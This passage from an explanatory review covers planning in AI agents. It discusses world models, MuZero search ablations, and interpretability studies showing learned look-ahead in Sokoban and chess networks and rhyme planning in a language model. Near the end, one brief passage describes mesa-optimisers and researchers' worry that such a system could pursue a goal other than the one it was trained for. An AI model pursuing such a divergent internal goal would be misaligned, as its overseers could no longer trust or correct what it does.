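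The world model was good enough to practise in, though it did not fully copy the game. A human who played in it as if it were the real game completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Language models that practise in their own latent space

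A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, already contains a lot of knowledge about the world. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (October 2026), Li, Bai and colleagues used one such model as both world model and policy. They kept the original network fixed and added two small sets of trainable weights, one for predicting and one for acting. The agent, called DWELL, predicts the latent state that will follow an action. It then receives a picture of the real result, and training moves the prediction closer to the latent state it forms from that picture. Between periods of real interaction, the policy trains on imagined sequences of latent states, without generating any pictures.

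The researchers compared DWELL with two model-free methods that used the same original model and the same amount of real interaction:

| Task | Better of the two model-free methods | DWELL |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 29% | 53% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 22% | 51% |
| Long household tasks | 10% | 18% |
| Finding the way around rooms | 73% | 39% |

On a fifth task, robot manipulation, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which method did better. Li and colleagues suggest that imagination helps most when the current picture doesn't show what to do. In the navigation task, the agent can often see which way to go.

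DWELL also used less computing time than the model-free methods. But it predicts only one next state for each action, so unlike Dreamer 4, it can't account for several possible results of the same action when it practises. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can't distinguish confident predictions from ambiguous ones. They also found that the world model has to keep learning. When they froze it early, the policy soon stopped improving, probably because it had begun to reach situations the model hadn't learned about.

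### What search adds to a trained policy

These successes don't show that the programs would have done worse with search. MuZero allows a direct comparison because it can search during training, when choosing an action, or both. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go and simulated robots. They scored performance on a scale where an untrained policy was 0% and the full MuZero was 100%.

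| Where MuZero used its search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To improve the policy during training | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes, and when acting in the test | 100% |

Hamrick and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the gain from search came during training, and that acting without search afterwards lost little. Search at the moment of action helped strongly only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program swings up a two-jointed pendulum. Even in training, looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable play at Sokoban and Go. They suggested that extra computing time might often be better spent on more practice than on search at test time.

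For robot control, *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) replaced the cross-entropy planner with a small network that takes the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. In tests with 200 attempts per task, the network moved a cube to its goal 99% of the time, compared with 67% for search. It did about as well as search at pushing a T-shaped block into place. Each decision took 100 to 130 times less computation. But the network learned from recorded demonstrations, so the result supports acting without search more than practising in imagination.

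A trained network can beat search partly because search often misses good plans. *IMWM* (2026) reports that a planner with a limited number of samples can fail even with a perfect world model, because it never tries the right actions. It adds a second network to suggest promising actions. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that after a wide search, it made little difference which of the remaining plans the planner chose. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from narrowing the options to sensible ones, which a trained network can do directly.

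Several systems combine the two designs. *LeFlow* (2026) trains a network to generate a path of latent states towards the goal, then works out the actions, which cuts planning time about tenfold. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) uses a world model to choose among short sequences of actions that a robot's policy suggests. This raised success by about 15% on average across five tasks, and by more when the policy was weak. Training the policy further worked even better, partly because the robot had little time to plan.

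The 2020 result doesn't hold everywhere, though. Agima, the agent that imagines pictures before acting, did far better at unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles than a similar model that acted directly.

### Good and bad models

Both designs depend on the world model, but its errors affect them differently. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) first compared simple versions of the two. Their decision-time planner predicted the results of taking each available action and then following a fixed policy, and chose the action with the best predicted results. Their background planner trained until its policy was the best possible according to the model.

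In these simple versions, the background planner, which practises in imagination, therefore relied more heavily on the model. It did better than the other planner when the model ranked the two resulting policies correctly and worse when the model reversed them. The researchers confirmed this in a small grid by giving both planners a series of models, ranging from one with the goal in the wrong corner to one with it in the right place.

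With neural networks, however, the decision-time planner did as well as the background planner or better, even though its predictions got somewhat worse when it looked further ahead. Alver and Precup attributed this to the background planner's training on imagined experience, which introduced the model's errors into its value function. The decision-time planner trained its value function only on real experience, so part of its advantage may come from better training data rather than from search.

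In some of the small mazes, the program never reached the best policy when it trained only on imagined experience. Dreamer 4 suggests that this is less of a problem with a better world model and a good starting point. Its last stage of training used only imagined experience, but started from a policy learned from real players and penalised moving too far from that policy.

### New situations and new goals

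Search should help most in new situations, where it can also make up for the policy's mistakes, as Zidan and colleagues point out. Alver and Precup found support for this in mazes that differed from the training mazes. Their decision-time planner did significantly better than the background planner at every level of difficulty.

Hamrick and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pacman game and tested it on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped only very slightly, and searching a lot made play worse. Searching with the game's real rules helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but still helped much less than training on the new mazes would have. Even a perfect model doesn't help much if the policy and value function that guide the search are wrong for the new maze.

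Hamrick and colleagues added search to an agent and measured the difference, while Alver and Precup compared agents that differed in training as well as in search. Together, the two studies suggest that search helps in new situations if the model still predicts well there and the values that guide the search remain roughly right.

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, improved performance outside the training tasks by having a decision-time planner focus on the relevant parts of a scene. The thesis also reports that most planners that imagine states to aim for will pursue these targets even when they are impossible to reach, which leads to erratic behaviour. Adding a network that rejects impossible targets improved several kinds of planning agent.

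Search has a clearer advantage when only the goal changes. A planner can keep its world model and score the predicted outcomes differently, while a policy trained for one goal must be retrained. Giving the policy the goal as an input, as Nguyen and colleagues do, avoids retraining for goals like those in its training data. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) includes a test for search in this setting, called DynaGoal, in which the planner works under changing conditions and time limits without retraining its world model.

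Systems that practise in imagination also take time to adapt when the world changes. In another of Sutton's experiments, a short path through the maze closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. One version of Dyna almost stopped reaching the goal, while two others reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps. When a shortcut opened in a different maze, only the version with a bonus for trying neglected actions found it. The others kept practising the old route because their world models contained no shortcut, so searching those models more thoroughly wouldn't have found it either.

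## Do networks with no built-in planner plan internally?

A neural network with no built-in search may still look ahead. It does many calculations between receiving an observation and choosing an action, and training could turn some of them into a search that nobody designed. The resulting behavior would look much like that of a network with a large collection of good reflexes, so researchers have to examine its internal calculations to tell the difference.

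Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a test that doesn't require the network to have a separate world model. By their definition, an agent plans if it does three things:

- It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- Its plans influence how it acts.

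They applied the test to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Each board was 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design from 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next. The network runs through all three layers in three passes, called ticks, before each move. Although DRC networks are model-free, they do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which searches with a learned model.

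### Reading the plan

The researchers looked for plans with *linear probes*, which are simple decoders like those used on brain recordings. A probe takes the network's numbers at one square, g, and gives each possible answer k a score:

score of k = wₖ · g

Here wₖ is a list of weights, one for each number in g. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the network. Because a probe can only multiply and add, it can't compute much, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in g.

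Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts:

- whether the agent will step onto this square later, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off this square later, and in which direction

In both cases, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers had to let it finish each puzzle first. They trained the probes on 3,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others.

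A probe might also succeed because the next moves are obvious from the layout of the board. To check this, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw board instead of the network's numbers, and these did far worse. Probes that read the network's numbers for a single square did almost as well as probes that read them for a three-by-three block, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it applies to.

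When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional arrow missing or wrong. The paths also change as the network runs. In one puzzle, the first path took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Following it would have blocked the corridor and left the agent unable to get behind the box. Over the next few ticks, a longer path that worked replaced the first one. In another puzzle, the network changed which target a box would go to.

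These revisions are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the other evidence. They are selected examples, mostly from boards that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. A network could also repair a faulty path without comparing how good two plans are.

### Changing the plan

To show that the network acts on these plans, the researchers changed them. They took a probe's weights for the answer they wanted and added them to the network's numbers at a square. Suppose a square has the numbers (2, 1, 0), the weights for "left" are (1, 0, −1) and the weights for "never" are (0, 1, 1). "Left" scores 2 and "never" scores 1. Adding the weights for "never" changes the numbers to (2, 2, 1), so "left" scores 1 and "never" scores 3. If the network uses the same information as the probe, it should now avoid that square.

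The researchers built boards with a short route and a long one. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
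|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The network clearly uses this information, but these were simple boards. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried to change single moves on difficult standard puzzles. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49% of the time, and at least one of the three other directions worked about 83% of the time. For the agent's own planned direction, these figures were only 7% and 21%. When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually went back to a better plan.

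### Walking in circles to gain time

If the network is planning, more time should improve its plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each puzzle, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plans steadily became closer to what the agent later did. During training, the agent also began to solve more puzzles with extra time at about the same point as clear plans appeared. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly after 16 steps.

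The network sometimes takes extra time without being made to. The agent walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a puzzle, even though every step has a small penalty. Making it wait six steps before its first move removed about 75% of these early circles. The decoded plans were less accurate when a circle began than at similar moments in other puzzles (51% against 68% on a standard score), and they grew faster during the circles. In new versions trained with an option to wait, which had a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced many of the circles. The network seems to have learned to delay when its plan is unfinished, much as chess players think longer when thinking is useful.

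### How paths grow and disappear

Bush and colleagues found that the network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. With three options per step, a ten-step search in one direction has 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches that meet in the middle have 2 × 243 = 486.

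Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that a box or the agent should leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by about 11%.

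The network builds a path in four stages:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends each path by one square at a time. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths turn mainly when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers. The weights that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it, which erases the path and lets another one grow.
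4. Where two paths compete for the same box, each direction suppresses the others until only the strongest is left.

To check the last stage, the researchers gave the network a box with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Normally, only one route stayed active for long. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active.

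The weights that extend a path encode where a box ends up after a push, so they amount to part of a world model. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer walls).

It is less clear whether the network compares plans by how good they are. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it doesn't, because they couldn't find a stored value for each plan. Their 2025 paper describes the strength of a path as similar to a value, since a dead end weakens the whole path and the network chooses the strongest one. But this strength doesn't measure the return, because longer paths are no weaker even though each step has a penalty. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. It therefore passes the second part of the test only in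 the loose sense that it drops paths that fail and keeps one that works.

The 2025 paper also presents the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. AI safety researchers worry that such a system's goal could differ from the one it was trained for, though in this network the difference is harmless.

Bush and colleagues also found early signs of planning in a more ordinary network, which keeps no information from one move to the next and seems to refine its plan from layer to layer. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any kind of environment.

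### A chess move two turns ahead

The best-known evidence from a more complex game comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network processes a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

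They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, then gives checkmate with a rook. A network that doesn't look ahead might choose the knight move based on learned patterns from similar positions. A network that looks ahead should also use information about the later rook move when it chooses the knight move.

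The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They changed one detail of the position so that the best move was different, and ran the network on both versions. Leela's network has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy the numbers for a single square from the altered version into the original and measure how much the probability of the correct move fell.

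The square where the player's *next* piece would land was unusually important. Patching it in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square had an effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to about 37%.

One part of the network often carries information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the present move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this single connection, one of about 1.5 million similar ones, had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the later move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

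These results show that the network uses a future move to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles that it gets right, but not that it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this question using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the later square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network evaluates each first move partly by what follows.

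Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in a line of play, though the fourth was hard to decode. How far the network looked ahead varied a lot with the type of puzzle. The squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect in either study, although a search would have to consider those replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been obvious. Cruz accepts that the results could come from sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

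Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee that the network will act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then "forget", and concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models write one word at a time, but they sometimes prepare for a later word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes to end that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

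The intervention matters because a model's activity can contain information about a later word without that information affecting the word it is writing now. In 2023, Pal and colleagues showed that later words can be partly decoded from a language model's activity, but Jenner and colleagues point out that the study didn't focus on whether this information affects what the model writes next. The rhyme experiment tested this, though Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind hold only for the particular prompts examined. Choosing an ending and writing towards it is also a much simpler kind of planning than solving a Sokoban puzzle.

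### Must a capable agent have a world model?

These studies examine particular networks, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a general result in *General agents contain world models*. Any agent, whatever its design, must have learned a predictive model of its world if it can reach enough long-range goals.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent sees the state completely and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For any goal of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent.

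In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose the motorway is jammed on 30% of trips, and the driver has to make ten trips. The driver can commit to meeting a jam on at most r of them, or on more than r. When r is 2, "more than two" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success. When r is 3, "at most three" is better, with a 65% chance. An observer who sees the driver switch to "at most" when r reaches 3 can infer that the probability of a jam is about 0.3, without knowing how the driver thinks.

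If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after some action, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error bound is about 7 percentage points for a probability of 30% and about 1.5 points for a probability of 1%. The agent might therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred disaster as impossible and still meet the conditions. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only pursues immediate goals doesn't need a world model.

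They tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent sees only partly and to agents that choose partly at random. For the random agents, δ has to be below one half.

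Much of the theorem's result follows from its assumptions. An agent that reliably chooses the more likely of two goals must already have some information about the odds, and few real systems have to choose this reliably across their whole environment. Richens and colleagues also stress that their result concerns what the agent's policy contains, not how the agent uses it. A policy trained on millions of trips could give all the right answers without simulating any trips when it chooses.

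### Adding chance to Sokoban

The theorem covers worlds with chance events, but the evidence for look-ahead comes mainly from games without them. In Sokoban, every push has one result. A chess player doesn't know what the opponent will do, but can plan for the best reply without probabilities. When the chess network considers two lines, they follow from different moves, not from different possible results of the same move. These networks may therefore look ahead as a deterministic optimiser does, by predicting one future for each plan.

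Bush and colleagues also examined a network that plays Mini PacMan, where the number of ghosts is partly random. They could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they call these results very preliminary and didn't test whether the network weighs different outcomes.

A version of Sokoban with slippery squares would be a better test. Suppose solving a puzzle earns 10 points and each move costs 0.1. A short route takes 10 moves, but with probability p the box slips on the last push and ruins the puzzle. A safe route takes 30 moves. The expected rewards are

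short route: (1 − p) × 10 − 1 = 9 − 10p

safe route: 10 − 3 = 7

An agent that maximises expected reward switches from the short route to the safe one when the chance of slipping passes 20%, while an agent that plans on the likeliest result switches only when it passes 50%. Researchers could use the colour of the square to show the chance of slipping, then see at what chance the network switches.

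A switch at 20% wouldn't be enough to show planning, because the network could have learned a stored value for each colour, just as a driver can avoid the bridge without thinking about accidents. The researchers would need to test combinations of colours and consequences that weren't in the network's training. They would also need to check whether, before the push, the network represents both where the box goes if it slips and where it goes if it doesn't.

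They could then edit the numbers they found inside the network. If they changed the loss it represents for a slip from 10 points to 5, a network that multiplies losses by probabilities should switch to the safe route at a 40% chance of slipping instead of 20%. They could also leave the loss alone and change the represented chance of slipping from 10% to 30%. A network that weighs both results should then switch to the safe route, while one that plans only for the most likely result should carry on as before, because the box still probably won't slip.
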